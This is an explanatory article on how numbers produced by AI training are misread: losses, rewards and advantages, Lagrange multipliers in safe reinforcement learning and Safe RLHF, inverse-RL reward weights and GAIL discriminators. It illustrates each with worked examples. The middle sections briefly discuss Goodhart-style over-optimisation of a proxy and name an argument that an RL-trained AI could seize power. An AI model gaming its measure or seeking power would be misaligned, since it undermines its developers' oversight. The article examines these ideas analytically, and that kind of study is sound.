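# Misreading the numbers that AI training produces: multipliers, logits, reward scores and losses

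## What does it mean to misread a number produced by training?

Machine learning builds a program by adjusting its internal numbers against examples or feedback, whereas older methods had people write the rules by hand. This adjustment is called training, and nearly every current AI system, including chatbots, is made this way. Training also produces many numbers, most with names borrowed from economics, statistics or everyday speech, such as price, probability, reward, value, loss and utility. Each name suggests how to interpret the number. For example, a price should equal what one more unit of something is worth, and a probability of 0.9 should be assigned to events that happen nine times in ten.

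Whether the suggested reading is correct depends on how the number was produced. Some readings are supported by a theorem, but only under conditions that a real training run may not meet, while others are only analogies. Misreadings matter because engineers and auditors use these numbers to check and correct what AI systems do. Someone who mistakes a score for a measure of honesty may approve the wrong systems and cite the score as justification.

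### How training works

Take a delivery firm that wants to predict how many days a parcel will take. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that half of its parcels arrive after one day and half after nine, and that the firm cannot tell in advance which is which. The model is then a single adjustable number *m*, the prediction. (A large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, but the procedure is the same.) Training needs a loss, a number that it tries to make small. A common choice is the squared error, averaged over the parcels:

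L(*m*) = ½(*m* − 1)² + ½(*m* − 9)²

The gradient is the slope of the loss, here 2(*m* − 5). Training starts from an arbitrary value and repeatedly takes a small step downhill, against the gradient. From *m* = 0, with a step size of 0.1, the prediction moves to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, then 2.95, and keeps approaching 5, where the slope is zero. The loss falls from 41 towards 16, the lowest it can go. The remaining 16 comes from the spread of the delivery times. Anyone who expects a good model to reach a loss of zero will misread it as a defect in the training.

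In reinforcement learning, a system learns from grades instead of correct answers. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a person, a program or another network grades the results. Training then adjusts the parameters to make actions that came before better grades more likely. Developers commonly add this stage after a language model has learned to predict text. The model is then the policy, and its actions are the pieces of text it produces.

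The remaining numbers are of three kinds. Outputs include predictions, scores and the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. Internal variables include the parameters, the activity of the network's units, and the weights that some algorithms attach to constraints. Training signals, such as losses and rewards, are used to guide the updates. A number can be of more than one kind. For example, the score from a reward model (a network trained on human or AI judgements to grade responses) is an output of that network and a training signal for another.

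### What the common names mean

Reward and return have precise meanings in reinforcement learning, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the standard definitions. Suppose a robot is at a junction. If it turns left, it collects 2 and the task ends. If it turns right, it collects nothing and enters a corridor, then collects 5 at the far end, where the task ends. The number given for each step is a *reward*. The *return* of a route is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the right-hand route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the left-hand route has a return of 2.

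The *value* of a state is the expected return from there onward under a given policy. A policy that turns right 60% of the time gives the junction a value of 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.5. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state. Under this policy, the advantage is +1.0 for turning right and −1.5 for turning left. Under the best policy, which always turns right, the junction's value rises to 4.5 and the advantages become 0 and −2.5. Turning right has a lower reward than turning left but a higher advantage, so someone who confuses the two will conclude that the robot should turn left.

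*Probabilities* are numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 over all the possible outcomes. Numbers can meet this definition without matching how often the outcomes happen. Forecasts that do match have *calibration*. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little, for example by saying "30%" every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days.

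A *utility* is a number that represents preferences, usually including preferences between gambles. If a person's utilities are 1 for coffee, 0.6 for tea and 0 for water, they are indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of coffee and a 40% chance of water. Multiplying all three numbers by 10 and adding 20 gives 30, 26 and 20, which represent the same preferences, since 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. Coffee's utility is 1.67 times tea's on the first scale and 1.15 times tea's on the second, so we can't determine the ratio from the person's choices.

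### Numbers that the data leave open

An invariance is a change to a learned quantity that leaves the loss the same, so the data cannot rule it out. The multiplying and adding in the coffee case is an example. A quantity is identified if the data and the loss determine its value, and most of the quantities with suggestive names are identified only up to some invariance.

These invariances can be much less obvious than a change of units. Suppose that people compare complete routes from the junction, and a network learns step-by-step rewards from their comparisons. Rewards of 0 for turning right and 5 for finishing the corridor fit the comparisons, but so do rewards of 9 and −5, because 0 + 0.9 × 5 and 9 + 0.9 × (−5) both equal 4.5. The general method for making such changes is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Here γ is the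 discount (0.9 in this example), and Φ is any function of the states that is zero where the task ends. In the example, Φ is 10 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. An auditor who looked at the second set of rewards might wrongly conclude that the trainers disliked the robot reaching the end of the corridor, and no number of further comparisons of the same kind would correct the mistake.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the rewards will be used. Skalse and colleagues treat the data as a function *f* of the true reward, and the intended use as another function *g*. The data suffice if any two rewards that agree on *f* also agree on *g*. Both sets of rewards above send the robot to the right, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of route, but it does prevent us from learning what people think of the corridor's end. The computer stores the −5 to as many decimal places as any other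 number, so a reader can't tell by looking at it that it is an arbitrary result of the fit.

Psychologists faced a version of this problem before anyone trained neural networks. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. The committee used a scale of loudness as its test case, and after seven years its members still disagreed. Stevens, a co-author of that scale, responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), where he proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing what they record. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) set out a similar scheme that also includes an absolute scale.

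| Scale | Permitted change | Example | What survives the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Football shirt numbers | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Order |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add any constant | Celsius, calendar dates, utility | Ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Mass, length | Ratios |
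| Absolute | None | Counts | Everything |

From this comes a criterion. A numerical statement is meaningful, for Suppes and Zinnes, if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of scale. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" fails. It seems true in Celsius if the temperatures are 20 and 10, but in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Comparisons of differences pass. Suppes and Zinnes take three days at 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, where the first rise is 0.95 times the second, and it is still 0.95 times the second in Celsius. (On the Kelvin scale, whose zero is not a convention, "twice as hot" is fine.)

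People often misread averages. Suppose one system gets marks of 1 and 5 and another gets 2 and 3, on a scale where only the order of the marks means anything. The first system has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as 3.5 keeps the order but lowers the first system's average to 2.25, below the second's. Stevens advised caution about conclusions drawn from such averages, but he did not want to outlaw them because they often lead to fruitful results in practice.

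For a trained number, the permitted changes are those that leave the loss on the training data the same. A claim about the number is meaningful only if none of these changes can alter whether it is true. When rewards are learned from comparisons of whole routes, for example, it is meaningful to say that turning right beats turning left, but not that finishing the corridor has a positive reward. Which changes are permitted depends partly on what the trainers assume about the data. The Bradley–Terry model, for instance, assumes that the chance of preferring one item to another depends on the difference between their scores, so the sizes of the differences carry information that a ranking alone lacks.

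### Four ways a reading can fail

A statement can pass this test and still be false, so making a meaningless statement is only one of the four ways to misread a number. The parcel firm can make all four mistakes.

1. *Unidentified number*: the loss does not fix the number. Let the firm replace the squared error with the absolute error, the plain distance between prediction and outcome. Every prediction from 1 to 9 now has the same average loss, namely 4. Training that starts at 0 stops near 1, and training that starts at 12 stops near 9. A manager who sees the 9 and plans for slow deliveries is reading the starting point.
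2. *Different quantity*: the loss fixes the number, but as something other than its reader supposes. The squared error does fix the prediction, at 5, which is the mean. No parcel takes five days. A customer who takes 5 for the likeliest delivery day has the right number and the wrong quantity.
3. *Missed optimum*: the reading holds only at the lowest point of the loss, and training stopped somewhere else. After four steps the firm's prediction is 2.95, which is neither the mean nor anything else of interest.
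4. *Out of range*: the reading held on the training data and fails elsewhere, or fails once somebody optimises the number itself. During a postal strike the mean is no longer 5. And if the firm fits separate predictions for a thousand routes and then sends everything by the route with the lowest, it will tend to pick one whose prediction came out too low by chance.

Longer training can fix a missed optimum, and broader data can widen the range where a reading is valid. Neither helps when the loss and data don't determine the number, or when it measures something other than what the reader assumes. In those cases, the firm has to change the loss or collect another kind of data.

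People often skip the question of the missed optimum altogether. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the habit a name, the Objective Satisfaction Assumption: the belief that training yields a model which actually satisfies its stated objective. They find it even in the standard textbook of reinforcement learning, which describes agents as having the goal of maximising their total reward. Against it they set a textbook decomposition. Write *f̂* for the model that training delivers and *f*\* for the best possible one. Then

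L(*f̂*) − L(*f*\*) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

where L is the loss over all the cases the model will ever meet. The approximation error arises because a network of finite size cannot represent every function. The estimation error comes from having finite and often biased data. The optimisation error comes from stopping before the lowest point. Maier and colleagues say that all three are nonnegative and that in practice none is zero, so the assumption almost surely fails.

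There is a small mistake in this argument. The optimisation error can be negative, because stopping early can make a model do better on new cases than it would have done at the lowest point of its training loss. The total error cannot be negative, so the conclusion still holds. But it is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't include the size of the error. After twenty steps the parcel prediction is 4.94, which is so close to the exact answer that no customer would notice the difference. "The model does not exactly satisfy its objective" is true of practically every trained model. Whether a given reading fails for that reason depends on how far off the model is, which someone has to measure.

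The argument is stronger for readings that go out of range. Maier and colleagues mention a vision model that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs but had in part learned to recognise foliage, so it may fail when an insect appears against another background. They also discuss Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the mathematical results they rely on, the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often there are extreme gaps between the measure and the goal people actually have, compared with how often the goal itself takes extreme values. Optimising the measure keeps helping if extreme gaps are rarer. If they are more common, the cases with the highest measure are increasingly those with the largest gap, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful.

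Those results cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. Their reasons are that nobody can measure the gap in advance and that it could grow in many ways. These seem good reasons to check a heavily optimised number before trusting it, but they do not establish which case any actual system is in.

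### How names invite the error

The complaint that names contribute to misreading is nearly as old as AI programming. McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) criticized colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In ordinary programming such names help, because the programmer already knows how to do the task that the name describes. A researcher who calls a main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the research was supposed to show, and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still believe that it implemented some part of understanding. He also criticized Conniver, an AI programming language he had helped to write, for calling several databases "contexts".

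The programmers McDermott criticized named code after what they hoped it did, whereas a quantity in machine learning mostly gets its name from its role in a derivation or from the target of the training. A "value network" is called that even when its parameters are still random and no update has brought its outputs near the value of anything. Such words tend to keep both their technical and everyday senses. *Strategic polysemy in AI discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) treats this as a pattern across the field, with "hallucination" and "agent" among its examples. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* (Tech Policy Press), Bender and Inie make McDermott's complaint about "reasoning" and "chain of thought".

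Turner (2024), in *Dreams of AI alignment*, applied this criticism to research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. His list of suspect terms includes "reward", "value function", "advantage function", "utility", "optimal" and "discount rate". "Reward", for example, suggests something that the system is after, but the number drives changes to the system's parameters. Turner grants that some of the terms are useful and that researchers need them to talk to each other. He asks people to spell out what the terms mean, at least in private, and estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to word games of this kind. He also makes the much stronger claim that much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to subtle word games.

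Some commenters disputed that last claim. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the terms are suggestive but didn't think this mattered much. He and Turner discussed an argument by Ajeya Cotra about how an AI system trained by reinforcement might come to seize power. Turner thought that without the word "reward" it would be harder to justify singling out her hypotheses about what such a system would pursue. Greenblatt replied that the argument would still hold if it used "thing that resulted in reinforcement" throughout. Another commenter preferred to criticize arguments rather than word choice. He uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average and didn't want to have to prove each time that he meant nothing more. Turner replied that he mostly objects to a word only after talking to the person and finding a corresponding mistake in their reasoning.

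Greenblatt is right that suggestive words are weak evidence against an argument. The exchange also suggests a useful test, which is to replace the name with its definition and see whether the conclusion still follows. The test doesn't settle whether Cotra's argument is sound, because an argument can pass it and still have a false premise. But it does catch clear cases where someone mistakes one quantity for another. For example, "the expected delivery time is five days" becomes "five is the average of one and nine", which shows a customer who stayed home on the fifth day why the average was no reason to expect the delivery then.

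## When is a Lagrange multiplier a price, and when is it not?

Developers often want a system to do a task well while keeping some unwanted effect under a limit. A delivery robot, for example, should finish its rounds quickly but bump into things at most 25 times a month. One common method subtracts a penalty of λ from the return for each collision, and adjusts λ during training until the number of collisions meets the limit. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable. Economists also call it a shadow price, because under certain conditions it equals the gain in the best achievable return per extra collision allowed. Those conditions describe a finished optimisation, but people usually read multipliers from the log of a training run.

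### Deriving the price

Suppose the robot can earn a return of at most 10√*c* if it accepts a cost of *c*, and that the limit *d* is 25. More cost always buys more return here, so the best policy uses the whole allowance and earns 50. The objective with its penalty, which mathematicians call the Lagrangian, is

ℒ(*c*, λ) = 10√*c* − λ(*c* − *d*)

For a given λ, this is highest where its slope in *c* is zero, so 5/√*c* = λ and *c* = 25/λ². A multiplier of 1 therefore gives *c* = 25.

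The multiplier 1 is also a price because it is the rate at which the best possible return, V(*d*), rises with the limit *d*. At the optimum *c* equals *d*, so the penalty term vanishes and V(*d*) equals ℒ. Raising *d* slightly changes the best *c*, but this has no first-order effect on ℒ because the slope in *c* is zero there. The best λ also changes, again with no first-order effect, because λ multiplies *c* − *d*, which is zero. Only the direct effect of *d* through the term +λ*d* remains, so V′(*d*) = λ. Calculating V(26) directly gives 50.99, a gain of 0.99, which is close to the multiplier of 1.

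The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats this as the central result of sensitivity analysis. An engineer who has solved the problem once can use the multipliers to estimate how much each limit reduces performance, without solving the problem again for every change she is considering.

The multiplier of 1 is accurate only near a limit of 25. At a limit of 100 it is 0.5. Someone who used the multiplier of 1 to forecast the effect of raising the limit from 25 to 100 would expect a gain of 75, but the actual gain is 50. The multiplier also depends on units. If the log records bumps in tens, the limit becomes 2.5 and the multiplier becomes 10, though the robot behaves the same. *Marginal values*, a set of course notes, makes both points about a factory, where the multiplier is in dollars per unit of a resource. It is a fair price for a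 little more of that resource, but possibly not for a lot more.

A multiplier of zero means that a looser limit would not raise the return, but an auditor could misread it as a sign that the developers considered safety worthless. Suppose the robot gains nothing from costs above 16, so that its return levels off at 40. A limit of 25 then no longer affects it, and the multiplier is 0. If the developers tightened the limit to 9, the multiplier would rise to 1.67. Even a positive multiplier measures only the return lost to the limit, not the harm the limit prevents. The arithmetic above is the same whether a bump means a scratched door or a broken arm, and any judgement about harm went into choosing the limit of 25.

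### Conditions for the price reading

The derivation assumes that the policy is optimal for its multiplier. If it isn't, the slope in *c* isn't zero and the first step fails.

It also needs some regularity, usually Slater's condition, which requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. A zero-tolerance limit rules out such a policy. With *d* = 0, the robot's cost is still 25/λ², which no finite λ brings to zero. A multiplier of 100 leaves a cost of 0.0025, and training would keep raising λ for as long as it ran, so the final value would reflect the length of the run.

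A multiplier can also fail to be unique where the return curve has a kink. If return rises by 2 per unit of cost up to 25 and by 0.5 per unit beyond it, then every multiplier between 0.5 and 2 is optimal at a limit of 25. Raising the limit by one unit gains 0.5 and lowering it by one loses 2, but a solver may print only one number. MOSEK, a company that makes optimisation software, warns in its documentation on *Sensitivity Analysis* that the classical textbook method takes little computation but can give misleading results.

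Finally, there must be no duality gap. Suppose the robot must either stay in the depot every day (cost 0, return 0) or drive every day (cost 40, return 40), with the limit at 25. The best permitted return is 0, and raising the limit by one unit doesn't change it. The Lagrangian method still gives a multiplier of 1, because λ = 1 minimizes the larger of 25λ (staying) and 40 − 15λ (driving). Both equal 25 there, and the duality gap is the difference between that 25 and the achievable 0. If the robot can drive on a random 62.5% of days, its average cost and return are both 25, the gap closes, and 1 is the correct price.

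Convexity guarantees this more generally. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix, proves that multipliers exist for convex problems by fitting a flat surface against the graph of the best achievable objective. The multipliers are the slopes of that surface. Reinforcement learning is not convex in a network's parameters, but Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as the theoretical support for Lagrangian methods. The result assumes an unrestricted choice of policies, so there may be a gap when a network can represent only some of them.

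### The multiplier during training

The standard rule updates the multiplier after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*C* − *d*))

Here *C* is the policy's current cost and η is a step size. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.035, the limit is 25, and the policy's cost stays at 50 for four rounds. Each round adds 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.875, so after four rounds the multiplier is 3.5. This calculation doesn't use the return. If the robot could earn 10√*c*, the true price would be 1, and if it could earn 1,000√*c*, the true price would be 100, but the log would contain 3.5 in both cases. Until training converges, the multiplier is a running total of past violations times a step size that the developer picked.

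The running total can still end up at the price, since it stops changing only when the cost equals the limit. Whether it gets there depends on the step size. Suppose the robot responds perfectly to each new multiplier, so its cost is always 25/λ². With η = 0.035 and a start at 0.8, the multiplier goes to 1.29, 0.94, 1.05 and 0.97, and settles at 1. With η = 0.05, it ends up alternating between about 0.80 and 1.49, while the cost alternates between about 39 and 11. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 25, so a summary of the run would look fine, although every policy in it is either unsafe or more cautious than necessary.

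*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains these oscillations with control theory. The usual update is integral control, which responds to the accumulated error and makes the cost and multiplier oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. The multiplier therefore peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. Someone who reads the multiplier when the cost is exactly at the limit will record it at its most extreme.

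Their remedy adds a term proportional to the current violation and one that responds to its rate of change, as in an industrial PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller. This damps the oscillation but adds settings that affect the multiplier. Over the four rounds above, the PID gains that Spoor and colleagues used would give a multiplier of 0.0125, starting from zero and ignoring any smoothing. The PID code in a 2026 textbook by Bista, discussed below, would add 7.75, mainly because its gains are larger and it adds the controller's output to the old multiplier instead of replacing the old multiplier with that output.

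*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single policy reveals little about the price. With the policy held fixed, the multiplier's objective is λ(*d* − *C*), where *d* is the cost limit and *C* is the policy's cost. This is a straight line in λ, so its minimum is at 0 if the cost is under the limit and at the largest permitted λ if the cost is over. If the cost equals the limit, every λ is equally good. Information about the price can therefore come only from how the policy responds when λ changes.

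Yu and colleagues replace this jump with a smooth response, which can raise the multiplier while the cost is still below the limit. On HASARD, a set of visual tasks with safety costs, their method beat the human baseline's mean reward in six of eighteen settings while staying within the cost budgets. But its multiplier is even less of a price than the usual one. In their theory, it matches the optimal multiplier if one of the method's parameters has a particular value, but the formula for that value contains the optimal multiplier, so a developer would already need to know the price to read it off.

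Many programs also cap the multiplier. With a cap of 0.5, the robot in the running example settles at a cost of 100 instead of 25, as if the limit were 100. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, when each data point has its own constraint, capping the multipliers amounts to relaxing the constraints that would have needed multipliers above the cap. In its experiments, the cap led to smoother fits that generalised better, but a multiplier at its cap is no longer the price of the limit the developer wrote down.

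### Safe RLHF and its successors

Dai and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes how it works. People compare pairs of responses for helpfulness, which trains a reward model, and for harmfulness, which trains a cost model. Ideally no response would have a cost above 0, but that is hard to enforce with a neural network, so training applies the limit only to the average cost. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to maximise *r* − λ*c*, where *r* is the reward and *c* the cost, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above 0 and falls when it is below.

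Even a fully converged λ would be hard to interpret here. Both scores come from comparisons, so their scale depends on how consistently people judged. If annotators agreed more about harm and the fitted differences in cost doubled, λ would halve without any change in the responses. Comparisons alone also don't determine the zero of the cost scale. Adding 3 to every cost fits the comparisons equally well but changes which language models satisfy the limit. To fix the zero, developers need another kind of data, such as labels that mark single responses as safe or unsafe. The limit also applies to the average cost, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones at any multiplier.

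Standard updates may also fail to converge. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that these updates generally guarantee convergence only for the average over all rounds, whereas developers deploy the model from the last round. They illustrate the problem with a game in which one player picks *x* to maximise the product *xy* and the other picks *y* to minimise it. The solution is *x* = *y* = 0, but simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows from 1 to about 1.64 in a hundred steps. Their algorithm corrects each update with a prediction of the next gradient. They prove that its last round converges to the solution if the model can represent any distribution over responses. For a real network they prove only that it gets close, with a remaining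 error that depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal policy and how accurate the estimates are.

Other successors avoid the running total. According to Du and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2024) first solve for the best multiplier with an explicit formula and then compute the policy. Of these methods, this one has the strongest case for producing a shadow price, because it optimises λ directly. But the formula assumes an ideal policy, so the result is the shadow price for an unrestricted model. Wachi and colleagues (2024) need a guess at the optimal multiplier as an input, and their guarantees weaken as the guess gets worse. Du and colleagues need no guess and train two models instead of three.

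### Two published price readings

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, tells students that the multiplier is "a learned price of constraint violation". In one sense this is right, because λ is the penalty the policy receives during training for each unit of cost, although this includes units below the limit. That penalty can differ from the marginal value of relaxing the limit, just as a shop can put any price on a coat regardless of what customers would pay for it. The two are equal at the optimum. Bista does not test whether they are equal in practice, but he warns that the multiplier can oscillate and that policies may violate their limits while it adapts.

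His worked example shows why accuracy would matter. A drone that provides network coverage has three possible moves, and each move's score is its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage, with λ set to 4. Moving to a busy area scores −0.4, hovering scores 2.0, and flying to the charger scores 2.7. The table marks hovering as the selected move and the charger as a fallback, which contradicts the formula. Hovering would score higher than the charger only if λ were below 3, so a drone that followed the formula would behave differently depending on whether λ had stopped at 2.9 or 3.1.

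*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim. Its system answers questions by searching a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, with separate budgets for search steps, words of context and changes to the working graph. Each budget has its own multiplier. An appendix derives the shadow-price theorem "under standard regularity" and then describes the latency multiplier in practical terms as the gain in accuracy from allowing one more search step on average.

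They do not compare this prediction with the accuracy gained when a budget actually changes, and several of their results suggest that the theorem's conditions don't hold:

- With a latency budget of 0.7, the average latency cost was 0.738. The constraint was still violated, so the update rule would have kept raising the multiplier.
- A version trained without multipliers used 28% more of the graph and 8% more time, but its accuracy was lower, at 85.0% against 87.3%. At a true optimum this can't happen, because a system free to spend more could always copy the thrifty one. At least one of the two was not the best possible policy.
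- Zhao and colleagues cite their multiplier of 0.004, against 0.001 for a rival method, as a sign of stronger "constraint learning". As a shadow price, a larger multiplier would mean that the constraint costs more accuracy. As a running total, it would reflect more past violation or a larger step size. In neither case does it measure how well the system learned.

If 0.004 were a shadow price, raising the latency budget from 0.7 to 0.8 should add about 0.0004 to the reward, or 0.04 percentage points of accuracy if a correct answer counts as 1. Random variation between runs would probably hide an effect that small. This doesn't affect the system's main results, because a multiplier can help keep a system within its budget without being a price, but those results don't support the practical reading either.

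*Learning Samples Importance* (2026) runs a direct test on another kind of constraint. It trains a model to predict the multipliers of data points that the original optimisation left out, then imposes the constraints for those points and measures how much the best objective changes. Groups of points with larger predicted multipliers tended to cause larger changes, clearly on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and less sharply on the more varied FLORA-Bench. This is good evidence that the multipliers rank constraints roughly in order of importance. Reading them as prices also requires their sizes to be right, and grouping points by multiplier size is a weaker check of that.

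### Eight tasks and 2,480 runs

Spoor and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard test suite. In four tasks a small robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four a body such as a hopper or an ant runs as fast as it can under a speed constraint. For each task they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten times each. They also trained policies at two cost limits per task, using a fixed "optimal" multiplier, a multiplier adjusted by the standard update, and one adjusted by a PID update.

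Plotting return against cost gives an estimate of the frontier, the best return achievable at each cost. The frontier's slope is the shadow price, measured here without using λ. The slope varied a lot between tasks and within them. In the task where the robot circles an area, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it. For the hopper, it is steep up to about 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again. The shadow price at one cost limit was therefore a poor guide to the price at another limit in the same task.

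The fixed multipliers are not prices in units of return per unit of cost. The code rescales the cost gradient to the same length as the return gradient, so that the two balance at λ = 1. The effective penalty is λ times the scaling factor. At a point on the frontier, the return gradient equals the slope of the frontier times the cost gradient, so the scaling factor equals that slope. With exact gradients, only λ = 1 would leave a policy at that point unchanged, whatever the task or the limit, and the scaling factor would equal the price. Real gradients are noisy, and the code averages the factor over time, which may be why other multipliers also produced intermediate trade-offs.

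The "optimal" fixed multiplier was the one at which the smoothed cost curve crossed the limit, but policies trained with it often missed the limit. In the circling task with a limit of 25, their average cost was 4.75. Policies trained with the PID update had an average cost of 23.37, although their average return was only slightly higher, at 46.10 against 45.16. The counts across all eight tasks and both limits are as follows.

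| Multiplier | Cases with average cost over the limit |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed "optimal" value | 7 of 16 |
| Standard update | 4 of 16 |
| PID update | 7 of 16 |

Spoor and colleagues attribute small deviations of the fixed-multiplier policies from the frontier to smoothing. They call one task anomalous, apparently the button-pressing one, and suspect that smoothing distorted its frontier more than the others. They also report high variance between repeated runs, and they tested only one PID setting and mainly one learning algorithm. So the miss in the circling task may partly reflect how they estimated the curve. But a developer who wanted to look up the right multiplier would also have to estimate the curve, and would rarely have 250 runs per task to do it.

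*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) found something similar on a smaller scale. The multipliers grew during training as the controller learned to respect its temperature limits. Controllers trained from the start with fixed multipliers close to the learned values violated the limits more often than the adaptive one. If the learned values had been exact prices in a well-behaved problem, fixing them should have worked about as well. Much of the benefit seems to come from adjusting the multipliers throughout training, and the final values alone don't preserve it.

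### Reward weights inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's demonstrations. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive the version they describe as the most popular, in which the inferred reward weights are Lagrange multipliers.

Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between walking paths, and one path has a view of the sea. The expert takes it 88% of the time. The method looks for choice probabilities that match this frequency, and among those it picks the ones with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the demonstrations. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of path *i*, and let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the path has the view and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to

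maximise −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, subject to Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ = 0.88 and Σ *p*ᵢ = 1

The Lagrangian has a multiplier θ on the matching constraint and a multiplier μ on the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting its derivative with respect to each *p*ᵢ to zero gives −ln *p*ᵢ − 1 + θ*f*ᵢ + μ = 0, so *p*ᵢ is proportional to e^(θ*f*ᵢ). The multiplier θ is called a reward weight because a person would choose with the same probabilities if the view gave a reward of θ and they made random errors, taking worse paths exponentially less often.

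With one alternative path, e^θ must equal 0.88/0.12, so θ is 1.99. With two alternatives, each has a probability of 0.06, so θ is ln(0.88/0.06) = 2.69. The expert takes the path with the view equally often in both cases, but its inferred reward is about a third larger in the second. An analyst could get the larger weight just by counting the two sides of the inland path as separate options. Someone who learned 1.99 where there was one alternative and applied it where there were two would predict that the expert takes the path with the view 79% of the time.

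In this small problem θ is a shadow price, because the entropy is concave, the constraints are linear, and there is no duality gap. With one alternative, lowering the required frequency from 88% to 87% raises the highest possible entropy by about 0.02, as θ = 1.99 predicts. But the price is in units of entropy, so it measures how much unpredictability the matching constraint removes. Treating it as the expert's reward requires assuming that the expert makes errors of the exponential kind. Even then, the weight depends on both how much the expert likes the view and how carefully the expert chooses. An expert who likes the view just as much but is less careful, and takes it 70% of the time, gets a weight of 0.85. An expert who always takes it has no finite weight, for the same reason that a cost limit of zero has no finite multiplier.

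The usual training procedure resembles the one for cost limits. It computes the best policy for the current weights, then moves each weight in proportion to the remaining mismatch in its feature. If there is one alternative to the view, and the weight starts at zero and is updated with a step size of 1, the weight is 1.60 after ten rounds and the policy takes the view 83% of the time. The weight is again a running total, so stopping early makes the expert seem less keen on the view.

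For longer tasks, Gleave and Toyer use causal entropy, which measures only how unpredictable the actions are given the information available to the agent at the time. Ordinary entropy over whole routes would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. They note that the resulting problem is not convex in general, although they solve it with the standard method for convex problems. Demonstrations, like comparisons of routes, don't fully determine the reward. Some rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well favour different policies, perhaps only in states the expert never visited, but those are the states that matter when someone reuses the reward in a new setting.

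### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) replaced the list of features with a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an example of behaviour came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy earns more reward for behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the expert. The two networks train in turn, and a policy can learn to imitate complex movements without anyone specifying which features to match.

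It is tempting to save the discriminator afterwards as a description of the expert's goal. With equal numbers of examples from both sides, an ideal discriminator outputs

D = *p*(expert) / (*p*(expert) + *p*(policy))

where the two terms are the probabilities of the behaviour under the expert and the policy. Early in training, when the policy chooses between the two walking paths at random, D is 0.88/1.38 = 0.64 for the path with the view and 0.12/0.62 = 0.19 for the other, so the policy learns to prefer the view. Once the policy also takes the view 88% of the time, D is 0.5 for both paths. A new policy trained on this discriminator would have no reason to choose either one. The discriminator's output measures the current difference between expert and policy, and successful training removes that difference.

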